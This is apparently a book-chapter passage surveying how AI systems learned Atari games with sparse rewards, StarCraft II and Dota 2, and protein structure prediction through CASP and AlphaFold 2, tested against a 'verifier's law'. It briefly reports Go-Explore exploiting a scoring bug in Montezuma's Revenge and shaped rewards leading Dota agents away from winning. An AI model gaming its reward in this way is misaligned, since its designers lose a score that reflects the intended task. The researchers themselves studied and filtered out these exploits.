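Go-Explore, which Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, developed at Uber, finds its own recordings. Its designers thought that programs with novelty bonuses had two weaknesses. They could use up the bonus near a promising place, wander off and forget how to return. They also kept taking random actions on the way back, which often made them fail before they got there. Go-Explore instead keeps an archive of situations and repeats four steps:

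1. It picks a situation from the archive, favouring those that seem likely to lead somewhere new.
2. It restores the emulator to exactly that state.
3. It takes up to 100 random actions, usually repeating the previous one so that the figure keeps moving in one direction.
4. It adds any new situations to the archive, along with the actions that led to them. If it has found a better route to a known situation, it replaces the old one.

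Go-Explore decides whether a situation is new by shrinking the screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels and looking for a match in the archive. This phase uses no neural network. Within 1.2 billion frames, it completed the first level of Montezuma's Revenge in 57 of 100 runs, and these took an average of 11 hours on one 22-core computer. The tree search that had greatly improved Go programs scores zero on this game, even when it can plan inside the emulator. Unlike random playouts in Go, which always end with a winner, nearly all random playouts in Montezuma's Revenge end with no points.

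The first phase produces a list of button presses, which works only if the game runs identically every time. The second phase trains a neural network to cope with random disturbances. It uses Salimans and Chen's method, but with Go-Explore's own recordings instead of a human one. The trained networks averaged 43,763 points, compared with an average of 34,900 for human experts and a world record of 1.2 million. The networks' average rose to 666,474 when the researchers had the archive track the character's position, room, level and keys.

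Go-Explore also found a bug that raises the score. A sequence of actions in the last room of a level stops the game from moving on to the next level, while gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing. In 51 of the 57 successful runs, the highest-scoring route used this bug. The researchers removed those routes before training the networks, which they could do only because they knew how the game was supposed to work.

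Some researchers objected that restoring saved states made the problem too easy. Ecoffet and colleagues replied that people train most robots in simulators, which can save and restore their state. Their later paper, *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021), tested the method with and without restoring states. The version that restores states used no game-specific knowledge and beat the average human on all seven sparse-reward games, including Pitfall!, where it scored 6,954.

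The other version never restores a saved state in the middle of a game. It trains a policy to travel back to a chosen situation by following the best known route, and then explores from there. The table compares the two versions when both use information about position and rooms:

| Game | Restores saved states | Travels back by playing |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 1,731,645 | 97,728 |
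| Pitfall! | 102,571 | 20,093 |

Go-Explore can therefore beat average human players without restoring states, although it scored much lower that way. The second version's scores were still rising when training stopped, so the table may exaggerate the difference. A trained policy also found more than four times as many new situations as random actions did, because it had to learn how to cross an obstacle only once, whereas random actions had to get past it by luck each time.

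### Agent57 and the long wait for Skiing

By 2020 several programs scored far above human level on most Atari games but still failed completely on a few. On a scale where 100 is human level, MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, scored 27,469 on Beam Rider but did no better than random play on Venture. DeepMind's Agent57 was the first program to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard set.

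Agent57 learns 32 policies at once, which differ in how much weight they give to novelty and to distant rewards. It measures novelty partly by random network distillation. A separate part of the program tracks which policies have recently scored well and uses those more often, while still trying the others. This works much like the rule that chooses moves in Monte Carlo tree search.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues report that Agent57 passed the benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames. Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye took longer. Skiing came last, after 78 billion frames, which would take 41 years to play at normal speed.

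Bellemare and colleagues had classed Skiing as easy because a player needs no special exploration to reach the bottom of the slope. But the program gets its whole reward at the end, based on its time plus a five-second penalty for each missed gate. It then has to work out which of its many actions caused the penalties. A typical discount factor (γ) of 0.99 makes this almost impossible, because a penalty that arrives 1,000 steps later counts for only 0.004% of its value. With γ at 0.9999, it counts for 90%. The researchers found that such a high γ made training unstable on other games, so Agent57's ability to choose a different γ for each game helped.

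*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) describes a modified Agent57, called MEME, that passed the benchmark on every game within 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. MEME trained all its policies on all the data, reused its stored experience more often, had a deeper network and included changes to keep training stable. It needed 9 times fewer frames than Agent57 on Road Runner and 721 times fewer on Skiing, with a median of 35 times fewer. The games and their scoring hadn't changed, so these savings came from better methods.

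Ecoffet and colleagues point out that DeepMind tested Agent57 on games that ran almost identically each time, which is easier than playing with randomly repeated actions. They report that Go-Explore surpassed the human level at about the same time on all the remaining unsolved games, under the harder conditions.

### Sparse rewards and verifier's law

Atari games with sparse rewards are counterexamples to the narrow reading of verifier's law, under which a clear outcome check is enough for AI to master a task. AI took years longer to learn Montezuma's Revenge than Pong, even though the emulator reads the score just as easily in both games.

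A defender of the full reading could appeal to Wei's fifth condition, a graded score. Scores in Montezuma's Revenge range from zero to more than a million, but nearly all of a beginner's attempts score zero, so a program can't use the score to tell which of them was better. The score is graded only for players who are already fairly good. This argument makes Montezuma's Revenge consistent with the law, but it also means that how easy a task is to verify depends partly on the learner's current skill.

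Skiing is harder to explain in this way. Every run gets a time, the emulator reads it instantly, and even small improvements show. The game meets all five of Wei's conditions, yet Agent57 took longer on it than on any other game. One reason is that the benchmark is unusually strict here, with the human score 92% of the way from random play to the best possible result. That can't be the whole explanation, because the DQN that Bellemare and colleagues trained scored about −26,400, worse than the roughly −17,100 from random play.

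The successful remedies reduced the number of attempts a program needed by rewarding novelty, starting from better positions or spreading information about distant rewards more effectively. (Designers can also add rewards for intermediate steps by hand, as OpenAI did for Dota 2.) None of these remedies made the final score easier to check. Wei's forecast that AI will eventually solve every solvable task that is easy to verify fits these results better, since programs had passed the human benchmark on all 57 games five years after DQN's results appeared in *Nature*. But they could train on billions of frames only because the games ran in an emulator.

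Ecoffet and colleagues also tried Go-Explore on a simulated version of the cup-and-cupboard problem. A robot arm had to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors, and it received a reward only when the object reached the right shelf. Neither a standard reinforcement learning algorithm nor one with a novelty bonus earned any reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves by restoring saved states of the simulator, which nobody can do with a physical arm. The policies trained from those solutions succeeded in 99% of trials.

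## StarCraft II and Dota 2, 2017–2019

The winner of a StarCraft II or Dota 2 game is as clear as in chess. But unlike the obstacles in an Atari game, which follow fixed patterns, the opponents adapt to the player. Each side also sees only part of what the other is doing, and a single game takes thousands of decisions.

In StarCraft II, two players each choose one of three races and start with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which the players use to construct buildings, raise armies and develop new technology. A player who loses every building loses the game. In Dota 2, two teams of five fight across a square map. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy's base. In both games, players see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings, so they have to scout the other side or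 guess its plans.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe OpenAI's program for Dota 2, OpenAI Five. They give these figures for the games:

| | StarCraft II | Dota 2 |
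|---|---|---|
| Sides | One player against one | Five players against five |
| Units under one player's control | Up to hundreds | Usually one hero |
| Typical length | 10 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Decisions per game | Thousands | About 20,000 for each hero |
| Possible actions at each decision | About 10²⁶ | 8,000 to 80,000, depending on the hero |

A chess player, by comparison, chooses among about 35 moves some 40 times in a game. StarCraft's number is so large because one action combines several choices: what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to act next. A player with 50 units can give an order to any of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, groups of them, and AlphaStar can aim the order at any of 65,536 points on the map. Many of these actions have much the same effect, so the game is less difficult than 10²⁶ suggests.

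Practice took more computing than in Atari. OpenAI ran its Dota 2 games at about half of normal speed because it could then fit slightly more than twice as many on the same machines. One training game could last two hours. Agents got plenty of practice only because so many games ran in parallel. DeepMind ran 16,000 StarCraft II matches at once for each agent it trained.

### AlphaStar's human replays

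DeepMind first used imitation learning to train a network on 971,000 replays from players in the top 22%. At each moment of a game, the network predicted what the player would do next, and training raised the probability it gave to the player's actual choice. DeepMind then trained it further on 16,000 games that very strong players had won. The resulting agent already ranked above 84% of human players.

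The next stage was reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. One part of the network predicted the result, and the algorithm made an action more likely if the game then went better than predicted. During training, this prediction could also use what the opponent saw. In a test against a fixed set of opponents, agents trained with this extra information won 82% of their games, compared with 22% for agents trained without it. A simulator can thus provide hidden information during training that the finished player doesn't need.

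In StarCraft II, reinforcement learning can steer an agent away from strategies it hasn't yet learned to use well. An agent that has learned to fight well with ground units will use air units badly at first and lose more often, so training makes it build fewer of them. Using air units well takes a precise series of actions over thousands of steps, which random variation is very unlikely to produce.

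DeepMind therefore penalised the agent for departing from human play. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities p of the original imitator and the probabilities q of the current policy, summed over the possible actions a:

D = Σ p(a) × ln[p(a) / q(a)].

If the imitator chooses air units 20% of the time and ground units 80%, and the current policy chooses air units 10% of the time and ground units 90%, D is 0.04. If the policy chooses air units only 0.1% of the time, D rises to 0.88. An agent can still move away from human habits when that wins games, but the penalty is large if it abandons an option altogether.

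The agents also practised particular human strategies. In some training games, the program took a plan from a human replay, including the first 20 buildings and units, and gave the agent extra reward for following it. This kept the agent using openings it might otherwise have dropped before learning to play them well.

### The league

Plain self-play can also cycle through the same strategies. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) uses rock-paper-scissors as an example. If an agent prefers rock, the next version learns to play paper, the one after that scissors, and the one after that rock again, so each version beats the one before it but none is better than the first.

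One solution is to train against an even mixture of all past versions. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent whose past versions played rock once and paper once does best with paper, and it switches to scissors only when past papers outnumber past rocks by more than two to one. The agent switches moves less often as training continues, and each move's share of the total approaches a third, which is the equilibrium.

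In StarCraft, an even mixture wastes many games on old versions that the agent nearly always beats. AlphaStar instead chose most of its past opponents with a probability proportional to

(1 − P)ᵏ,

where P is the agent's chance of beating that opponent and k sets how strongly the choice favours difficult ones. With k = 2 and three opponents that the agent beats 90%, 70% and 50% of the time, it would play 3%, 26% and 71% of these games against them.

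DeepMind also trained agents to find weaknesses in the others. Together they formed what DeepMind called a league:

| Agents | Main opponents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 3 main agents, one for each race | Each other and all past players | Learn to beat everyone |
| 3 main exploiters | The main agents | Find flaws in the main agents |
| 6 league exploiters | All past players | Find strategies that nobody in the league can beat |

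When an exploiter beat its targets in more than 70% of games, or reached its time limit, the league kept a frozen copy of it for the main agents to practise against. A main exploiter then returned to its original imitation of human play and started looking for another weakness. Training lasted 44 days and created almost 900 players.

In a smaller test with one race on one map, main agents trained without exploiters reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1,693, and also adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

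The same test compared plain self-play with an equal mix of self-play and games against past versions. The resulting agents had almost equal ratings, 1,519 for self-play and 1,540 for the mix. But the self-play agent's win rate against its hardest past version averaged only 46%, compared with 71% for the mix. A rating based on average results can therefore hide this kind of forgetting.

### AlphaStar's results against people

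In December 2018 AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar: Mastering the real-time strategy game StarCraft II* (2019), which announced the wins in January, each agent had played the equivalent of up to 200 years of StarCraft during training. But this version could play only one race, on one map, and it could observe every visible part of the map at once, whereas human players have to move a camera. A prototype that used a camera lost its one game against Komincz.

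The final version of AlphaStar viewed the game through a camera and was limited to 22 actions in any five seconds. When DeepMind relaxed the limit in a test, the agent got worse, which suggests that its strength did not come simply from a computer's speed and precision. One possible reason is that it spent more of its training on fine control and less on strategy.

This version of AlphaStar played anonymously on the public server Battle.net in 2019. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 active players in Europe, which left roughly 180 people ahead of it. Its rating ranged from 5,835 to 6,275 depending on the race, while Wünsch's was about 6,340.

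The final agent played only 30 games with each race, and its opponents didn't know whom they were facing. Vinyals and colleagues point out that these games don't measure how well AlphaStar would do against someone who could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses. The attacks on KataGo are a reason to take that caveat seriously.

### Training without human data

Vinyals and colleagues also measured how much each use of human data contributed. They rated the resulting agents on the same scale as some of the game's built-in opponents:

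| Player | Test rating |
|---|---|
| A player that never acts | 0 |
| **Reinforcement learning without human data** | **149** |
| Built-in opponent, Very Easy | 418 |
| Built-in opponent, Elite | 603 |
| **Imitation only** | **936** |
| **Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation** | **1,020** |
| **The same, with the penalty for departing from human play** | **1,400** |
| **The same, with human strategies as well** | **1,540** |

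Without human data, the agent ended up weaker than the game's easiest opponent. Starting from imitation made it much stronger, but reinforcement learning then added only 84 points to what imitation had achieved alone. With the penalty for departing from human play, reinforcement learning added 464 points. The agent seems to have needed human play as a guide throughout training, not just as a starting point.

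Every reinforcement learning agent in the table learned from the same check on who had won. Training on that check made competent players excellent, but it could hardly produce a competent player from scratch. DeepMind concluded that an agent without prior knowledge would have "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies in a game as complex as StarCraft II.

This conclusion may be too strong. The test covered one map and one pairing of races, and it stopped after 10¹⁰ steps. At the training speed Vinyals and colleagues report, an agent in the full league processed about twenty times as many steps. DeepMind had also trained the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol on human games, then found within two years that it could do better without them.

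AlphaGo Zero could learn from the better moves its tree search found, but *AI and Wargaming* (2020) notes that AlphaStar did no such search. Human replays were therefore AlphaStar's only outside source of good play to copy.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI, by contrast, used almost no human recordings. Five copies of one neural network, one for each hero, learned through self-play. They played 80% of their games against the latest version of themselves and the rest against older versions.

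Training lasted ten months, with interruptions, and used up to 1,536 GPUs for learning and 172,800 CPUs for running games. It took about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing, where one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. OpenAI also used its training platform, Rapid, to train a robot hand.

At first OpenAI waited for each game to finish before training on it. By then the data could be hours old, and the network had changed so much that the data was often useless or even harmful. In the final system, each machine sent its data after every 34 seconds of play. Most of the data therefore arrived long before either side had won, so training had to rely on the network's own estimates of how the game would go, as it had with TD-Gammon in backgammon.

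### Rewards for gold, experience and survival

A win alone is a weak signal in Dota 2 because, as in Skiing, the reward comes only at the end, and the program has to work out which of thousands of decisions earned it. Discounting also shrinks that reward. In its small-scale tests, OpenAI normally used a discount factor of 0.9993 per decision, which reduces a win 45 minutes away to less than a millionth of its value. With that factor, the prospect of winning would have almost no influence on how an agent played at the start of a game.

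OpenAI therefore used a shaped reward, which adds points for intermediate events that its designers believed would lead to a win. Members of the team drew up the list at the start of the project from their knowledge of the game and made only small changes later. It includes:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
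| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | The hero who gains it |
| Gaining 100 experience points | 0.2 | The hero who gains them |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who makes the kill |

The designers penalized killing an enemy to reduce the total reward for a kill, which also brings a lot of gold and experience.

Three adjustments keep these rewards closer to the aim of winning:

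- The program subtracts the average reward of the enemy heroes, so a team gains nothing if both sides collect gold equally fast.
- Everything except the reward for winning shrinks by 40% for every ten minutes of play, because heroes become much more powerful and would otherwise earn most of their reward late in the game. A win is worth as much as about 830 gold at the start, but about 6,400 gold after 40 minutes.
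- A setting called team spirit, τ, controls how much the heroes share. A hero with an individual reward of ρ receives (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄, where ρ̄ is the team's average. If one hero earns 1 point and the others nothing, a τ of 0.3 gives that hero 0.76 and each teammate 0.06. With τ at 1, all five get 0.2. OpenAI started at 0.3, so that heroes first learned to fight for themselves, and later raised τ to 1.

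The designers also made some skills easier to discover. A powerful creature called Roshan waits at a fixed place on the map. Early agents were too weak to kill it, and by the time they were strong enough, they had learned to stay away. OpenAI therefore gave Roshan a random amount of health in each training game, sometimes close to zero. This is similar to starting a game of Montezuma's Revenge near the key.

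OpenAI trained one agent with winning as its only reward. For this run it raised the discount factor to 0.99996, so that a win 45 minutes away kept almost half its value. It measured skill on the TrueSkill scale, where random play scores 0 and a player about 8 points ahead wins 80% of games. The agent reached 155, compared with about 105 for a bot with hand-written rules and 254 for the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions.

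The agent therefore learned to play from a reward for winning alone, which surprised Berner and colleagues. It needed much more practice than with the shaped reward, and it remained weak early in the game. The gap between 155 and 254 is weak evidence of how much the shaped reward helped, because the win-only run was a small experiment and OpenAI Five trained on a far larger scale.

Shaped rewards can also lead an agent away from winning. At one stage all five heroes stayed together on a single path across the map, which earned more in the short term but gave up resources elsewhere. Later, a researcher found by accident that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero made the network win about 55% of games against the unaltered version. Berner and colleagues think training missed this improvement because it hardly changed the shaped reward.

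### OpenAI Five's results and restrictions

OpenAI Five lost both of its games at The International, the annual world championship, in August 2018. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning champions, 2–0, in games of 38 and 21 minutes.

OpenAI then let the public play against the program for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games and lost the other 42 to 29 teams. OpenAI's count of wins includes 3,140 games that people abandoned, and without those the program won 99.0%. Public play is a better test of hidden weaknesses than a single match, since thousands of people were free to try strange strategies and reuse whatever worked.

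However, OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the 117 heroes, and both sides played without a few items that let a player control several units. Hand-written rules determined which items its heroes bought, which they kept ready for use, in what order they improved their abilities, and how they used the courier that delivers purchases. At each step, the program also received about 16,000 numbers describing the game, while people have to read the screen and click through menus for some of that information.

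The small selection of heroes may have mattered less than it seems. When OpenAI trained with 80 heroes instead of 17, early progress was only about 20% slower. OpenAI didn't test whether this held at a professional level.

### Human data and designer knowledge

Neither game fits the narrow reading of verifier's law. The winner is as clear in StarCraft as in Go, and DeepMind could run thousands of matches at once, yet an agent trained only on match results lost to the Very Easy opponent. Human data and shaped rewards, like the remedies in Atari, reduced the number of games needed for training but did not make the result easier to check.

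OpenAI's list of rewards lets a computer grade a game in progress, so a defender of the law could call it a form of verification. But the list measures something other than winning, as the episode with the 128 parameters illustrates, and it was useful because it drew on people's knowledge of good play. The game also counts gold and experience automatically, so these rewards took almost no extra effort to measure, whereas a robot folding shirts has no such counter.

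Training only on who won was enough to reach a fair standard in Dota 2, though slowly, but it achieved very little in StarCraft. The two ratings can't be compared exactly because they use different scales and come from different algorithms. One likely reason this training worked less well in StarCraft is the game's much larger choice of actions. Another may be that Dota 2 sends a steady stream of computer-controlled soldiers towards each base, so even two aimless teams will probably finish a game. In StarCraft, two players who haven't learned to attack may never destroy each other's buildings, which leaves no winner to learn from.

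### Later systems

Within months, OpenAI trained a new agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final version of the software, and it won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. Training took two months and about a fifth of the computing used in the original run, because it avoided that run's many changes and failed experiments. Rerun played under the same restrictions as OpenAI Five, and no program seems to have beaten the best professionals with all the heroes available.

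AlphaStar's rank also appears to stand. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an open-source program that built on AlphaStar's methods but played only one of the three races. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) still use AlphaStar as their main example of success in StarCraft II.

General-purpose language models are much weaker at StarCraft II than AlphaStar. Agents such as the one in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) play through a text interface that leaves out fine control of units. According to *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025), most of the models in the first tests of this interface could beat the game's built-in opponent at level 5 out of 10. AlphaStar won 96% of its games against level 7 after imitation learning,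 before any reinforcement learning.

Models can also write a program that plays for them. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave nine models an hour each to write a bot for the original StarCraft. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, produced bots that won only 7% of their games against three of the strongest bots written by people. An hour is very little time, though, and most of the models that did best had spent more of it practising against strong opponents.

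## Protein structure prediction and its blind contests, 1994–2026

A computer can generate practice games of chess or StarCraft II and determine who won. Protein structure prediction lacks both advantages. A laboratory usually needs months or years to determine a protein's shape, and simulations have been too slow and inaccurate to replace that work. Yet in a 2020 blind test, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most single proteins about as accurately as experiments measure them. AI therefore mastered at least one physical problem without quick, inexpensive trials.

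A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, and they know billions of sequences. But by 2021 they had worked out the shapes of only about 100,000 different proteins, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), which describes AlphaFold 2. Protein structure prediction means calculating the shape from the sequence.

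In principle, a computer could calculate the forces between a protein's atoms and follow the chain as it folds. Jumper and colleagues give three reasons why this had worked badly even for medium-sized proteins: it takes too much computing, a protein's stability depends on its surroundings, and models of the forces aren't accurate enough. Random search doesn't work either, because a protein has far too many possible shapes, as Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in 1968. For a chain of 100 amino acids, it would take around 10⁵² years.

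### Testing predictions against unpublished structures

In the early 1990s, several groups reported rapid progress, but their methods did poorly in real use. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), who helped to assess the 2020 contest, explain in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that some of the "predictions" may have come from people who already knew the answer. In 1994 John Moult of the University of Maryland and others therefore started a blind test, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, or CASP. It takes place every two years:

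1. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures they have just determined or expect to determine soon. They have to keep the data secret, so CASP rules out papers, preprints and conference presentations until the predictions are in.
2. The organisers publish the sequences, and teams send in predicted structures, typically within three weeks.
3. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory structures without knowing which team made which prediction.

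The contest depends on laboratory work that doesn't always finish on time. According to *Target highlights in CASP13*, laboratories offered 75 proteins and complexes in 2018, but the organisers cancelled eight because their structures didn't arrive in time or information about them came out early.

The main score is the global distance test, or GDT. A computer lays the predicted structure over the real one and measures how far the central carbon atom of each amino acid is from its true position. It then calculates

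GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4,

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (Å) of the right place, P₂ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom. Suppose a protein has 100 amino acids, and a prediction puts 40 of them within 1 Å, 60 within 2 Å, 80 within 4 Å and all 100 within 8 Å. Its score is (40 + 60 + 80 + 100)/4 = 70.

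Lupas and colleagues give a rough guide to the scale. A score of about 20 is little better than random, 50 means the overall shape is right, and 70 means the local arrangement is also accurate. Above 95, a prediction is as accurate as a model built from experimental data.

GDT gives credit for a partly correct structure. A prediction that places 90 of 100 amino acids perfectly but has a tail of ten that are each 30 Å off scores 90, while one in which every amino acid is 9.5 Å off scores 0. Both have a root-mean-square error, a more common measure, of about 9.5 Å.

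Once a laboratory structure exists, a computer can score any number of predictions against it very quickly. If the laboratory work costs L, the earlier formula for the cost of training becomes

L + N × (t + v),

where t is now the time it takes to make a prediction and v the time it takes to compare it with the answer. L is very large, but laboratories pay it only once. In 2024 teams sent in more than 128,000 entries for 101 structures, according to Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), the organisers, in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*. If each structure had taken a year to determine, this would come to about seven hours of laboratory time per entry, and the figure falls every time someone uses the structures again.

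### From 1994 to the first AlphaFold

At the first CASP, predictions for proteins without known relatives were essentially random. Teams did better when a laboratory had already determined the structure of a related protein, because proteins with a common ancestor usually keep the same overall shape even after their sequences diverge widely. Better search tools found increasingly distant relatives, so predictions improved steadily until about 2002. Overall progress then almost stopped until 2016.

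Physical calculations helped only a little. At the first contest, adjusting a model to lower its calculated energy seemed only to make its errors worse. In 2018, teams could try to improve a model that the organisers gave them. Read, Sammito and colleagues (2019) found in *Evaluation of model refinement in CASP13* that only 7 of 32 groups did better than returning the model unchanged. The successful groups relied on physical calculations, so these could correct small errors even though they couldn't reliably fold a whole protein.

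The next advance came from comparing related sequences. If a protein's relatives that have a larger amino acid at position 12 tend to have a smaller one at position 87, the two positions probably touch, and a change at one has to make room for a change at the other. Researchers had hoped to use such patterns since the first CASP, but many correlations are indirect. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C may also change together without touching. From about 2010, new statistical methods reduced this problem by considering all pairs at once. In 2017 researchers showed that neural networks could get more information from the same comparisons, including estimates of the distances between amino acids.

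The effect was greatest on the hardest proteins:

| Contest | GDT on the hardest proteins |
|---|---|
| 1994 | Predictions essentially random |
| 2016 | Best predictions around 40 |
| 2018 | Best predictions above 60 |
| 2020 | AlphaFold 2 usually above 80, the best of the others below 60 |

DeepMind's first version of AlphaFold won in 2018 but made the best prediction in only about a third of cases. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who had entered a competing system, later wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that this result was still within the usual range of academic progress.

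### AlphaFold 2 at the 2020 contest

AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT of 92.4. Its median error along the protein's backbone was about 1 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best team.

The results were so good that one assessor wondered whether the team, whose identity was still secret, had cheated. Lupas and colleagues offered a test that ruled this out, using a protein from a single-celled organism whose structure nobody knew. They had had X-ray data on the protein for almost a decade but had been unable to work out its structure. Such data are much easier to interpret with a good approximate model, and AlphaFold 2's prediction was accurate enough for Lupas's group to solve the structure easily. The next best predictions had the right overall shape but too many local errors to be much use.

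### How AlphaFold 2 learned

AlphaFold 2 learned mainly by supervised learning, in which a training algorithm adjusts a network to bring its predictions closer to known answers. The answers came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures determined in laboratories. For each protein, the network received its amino-acid sequence, a table of related sequences and, where available, a few related structures.

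The first part of the network repeatedly updates a table of information about every pair of amino acids. It processes the amino acids in groups of three, because the distances between them have to be consistent. If A is 5 Å from B and B is 5 Å from C, then A and C can't be more than 10 Å apart. The second part turns this table into atom positions. The program then feeds the result back through the network several times to improve it.

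Training reduces an error that is roughly

the average of min(dᵢⱼ, limit),

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between atom i and its true position when the computer lines up the two structures on amino acid j. The limit stops a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating the average. The network therefore learns how far off each atom is and in which direction to move it, which is far more than it could learn from a single score. For the toy robot arm that had to put a cup in a cupboard, the equivalent would be a record of the right move at each of the ten steps. Datasets of robot demonstrations provide something similar.

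DeepMind also used the network's own predictions as training data. A first version predicted structures for 355,993 sequences that mostly had no laboratory structure, and the researchers kept the predictions in which it was most confident. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from the Protein Data Bank. They gave the new network less information about related sequences than the first, so it couldn't easily copy the earlier answers. Training on the predictions made the network considerably more accurate. The method needs a reasonable way to tell good predictions from bad ones, and AlphaFold 2's confidence correlated at 0.76 with its actual accuracy on more than 10,000 recent structures.

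The first stage of training used about 10 million examples. If the final network drew a quarter of them from the Protein Data Bank, each of roughly 100,000 proteins would have appeared about 25 times. At even six months per protein, the laboratory work on them would total 50,000 years, but training took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips.

AlphaFold 2 also depended on related sequences, which were useful even if nobody had determined the structures of those proteins. Its accuracy fell sharply when it had fewer than about 30 of them, but having more than 100 made little difference. Removing two large databases, which include sequences from organisms in soil and seawater, lowered its average GDT on the 2020 contest's proteins by 6.1 points.

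### Answers paid for in advance

Structure prediction supports verifier's law if a check counts as easy once the laboratory work behind it has been done. Wei counts such checks as easy, noting that an answer key can make a difficult task easy to check. With a laboratory structure to compare against, protein prediction does well on all five of Wei's conditions. The answer is objective, the comparison is fast, a computer can make many comparisons at once, there is little noise, and GDT gives a graded score.

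Without the archive of known structures, a predicted protein structure is much harder to check than to produce. AlphaFold 2 can predict the structure of a protein with 384 amino acids in about a minute on one graphics processor, but a laboratory may need a year to check it. After decades of experiments, known structures covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021). AI mastered this task because governments and laboratories had already spent billions of dollars determining structures by experiment, mostly for other reasons.

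However, the law doesn't explain the timing. CASP has used the same kind of check since 1994 and GDT since 1998, and progress still almost stopped for 14 years. A defender could reply that AI needed more answers, since the archive grew throughout this period. But all the laboratory structures used to train AlphaFold 2 were public by the end of April 2018, months before the first AlphaFold won that year's contest. New training structures therefore can't explain the large improvement between 2018 and 2020. (AlphaFold 2 could look up newer structures when it made its predictions, and it had newer sequence databases, so the comparison isn't perfect.)

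The first AlphaFold predicted distances between amino acids and then used a separate procedure to build a structure that fitted them. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 as a single system that predicts the final positions of the atoms from the sequence. Lupas and colleagues consider this an important part of its success.

Having answers is also different from being able to check them. A machine that could instantly calculate the GDT of any proposed structure without revealing the real one would meet Wei's five conditions as well as the archive does. But a program that learned only from the machine's scores would have to search a vast number of shapes, most of them about equally bad, much as a beginner at Montezuma's Revenge searches for the first key. AlphaFold 2 avoided that search because the archive supplied the correct positions. Its success is therefore stronger evidence of the value of recorded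 answers than of easy checking.

### What remained difficult in 2022 and 2024

After 2020 the organisers added harder tasks to CASP, including RNA (a chain molecule related to DNA) and molecules that can take several shapes. The 2022 contest brought a very large improvement in predicting complexes, in which several proteins fit together. By 2024 progress had slowed:

| Task | Results in 2024 | Likely obstacle |
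|---|---|---|
| Single proteins | Median GDT of the best predictions above 90 | Few errors left beyond the uncertainty of the experiments |
| Protein complexes | Leading teams predicted slightly more than half to high accuracy | Varies |
| Antibodies attached to their targets | Poor scores on three of eight | No shared evolutionary history where the two molecules meet |
| RNA | Poor unless a related structure was known | Few known structures |
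| Molecules with several shapes | High accuracy for previously unknown shapes in one of ten cases | Few examples, and no single right answer |

The figure for complexes comes from *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* and the others from Kryshtafovych and colleagues.

RNA is a useful comparison, since teams entered the same contest and assessors could use the same GDT score. Neural networks predicted RNA structures no better than older methods did. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is that there are few known RNA structures to learn from. Laboratories added only 116 RNA-only structures to the Protein Data Bank in 2024. If this is right, AI needs many known answers, and a good way of scoring new predictions can't replace them. But RNA also folds differently from protein and may be harder to predict.

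Molecules with several shapes fit verifier's law better, because predictions are harder to check when a laboratory may have observed only some of those shapes. In 2024, for example, the closest prediction for a piece of HIV RNA lay between two known shapes, and the organisers couldn't tell whether it was wrong or a real shape that nobody had observed yet.

Even for single proteins, predictions have become good enough to expose errors in the laboratory structures they are scored against. In 2024 an assessor used predictions to suggest possible improvements to three of those structures. Once predictions are about as accurate as the experiments, a higher score no longer clearly means a better prediction.

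### The 2026 contest

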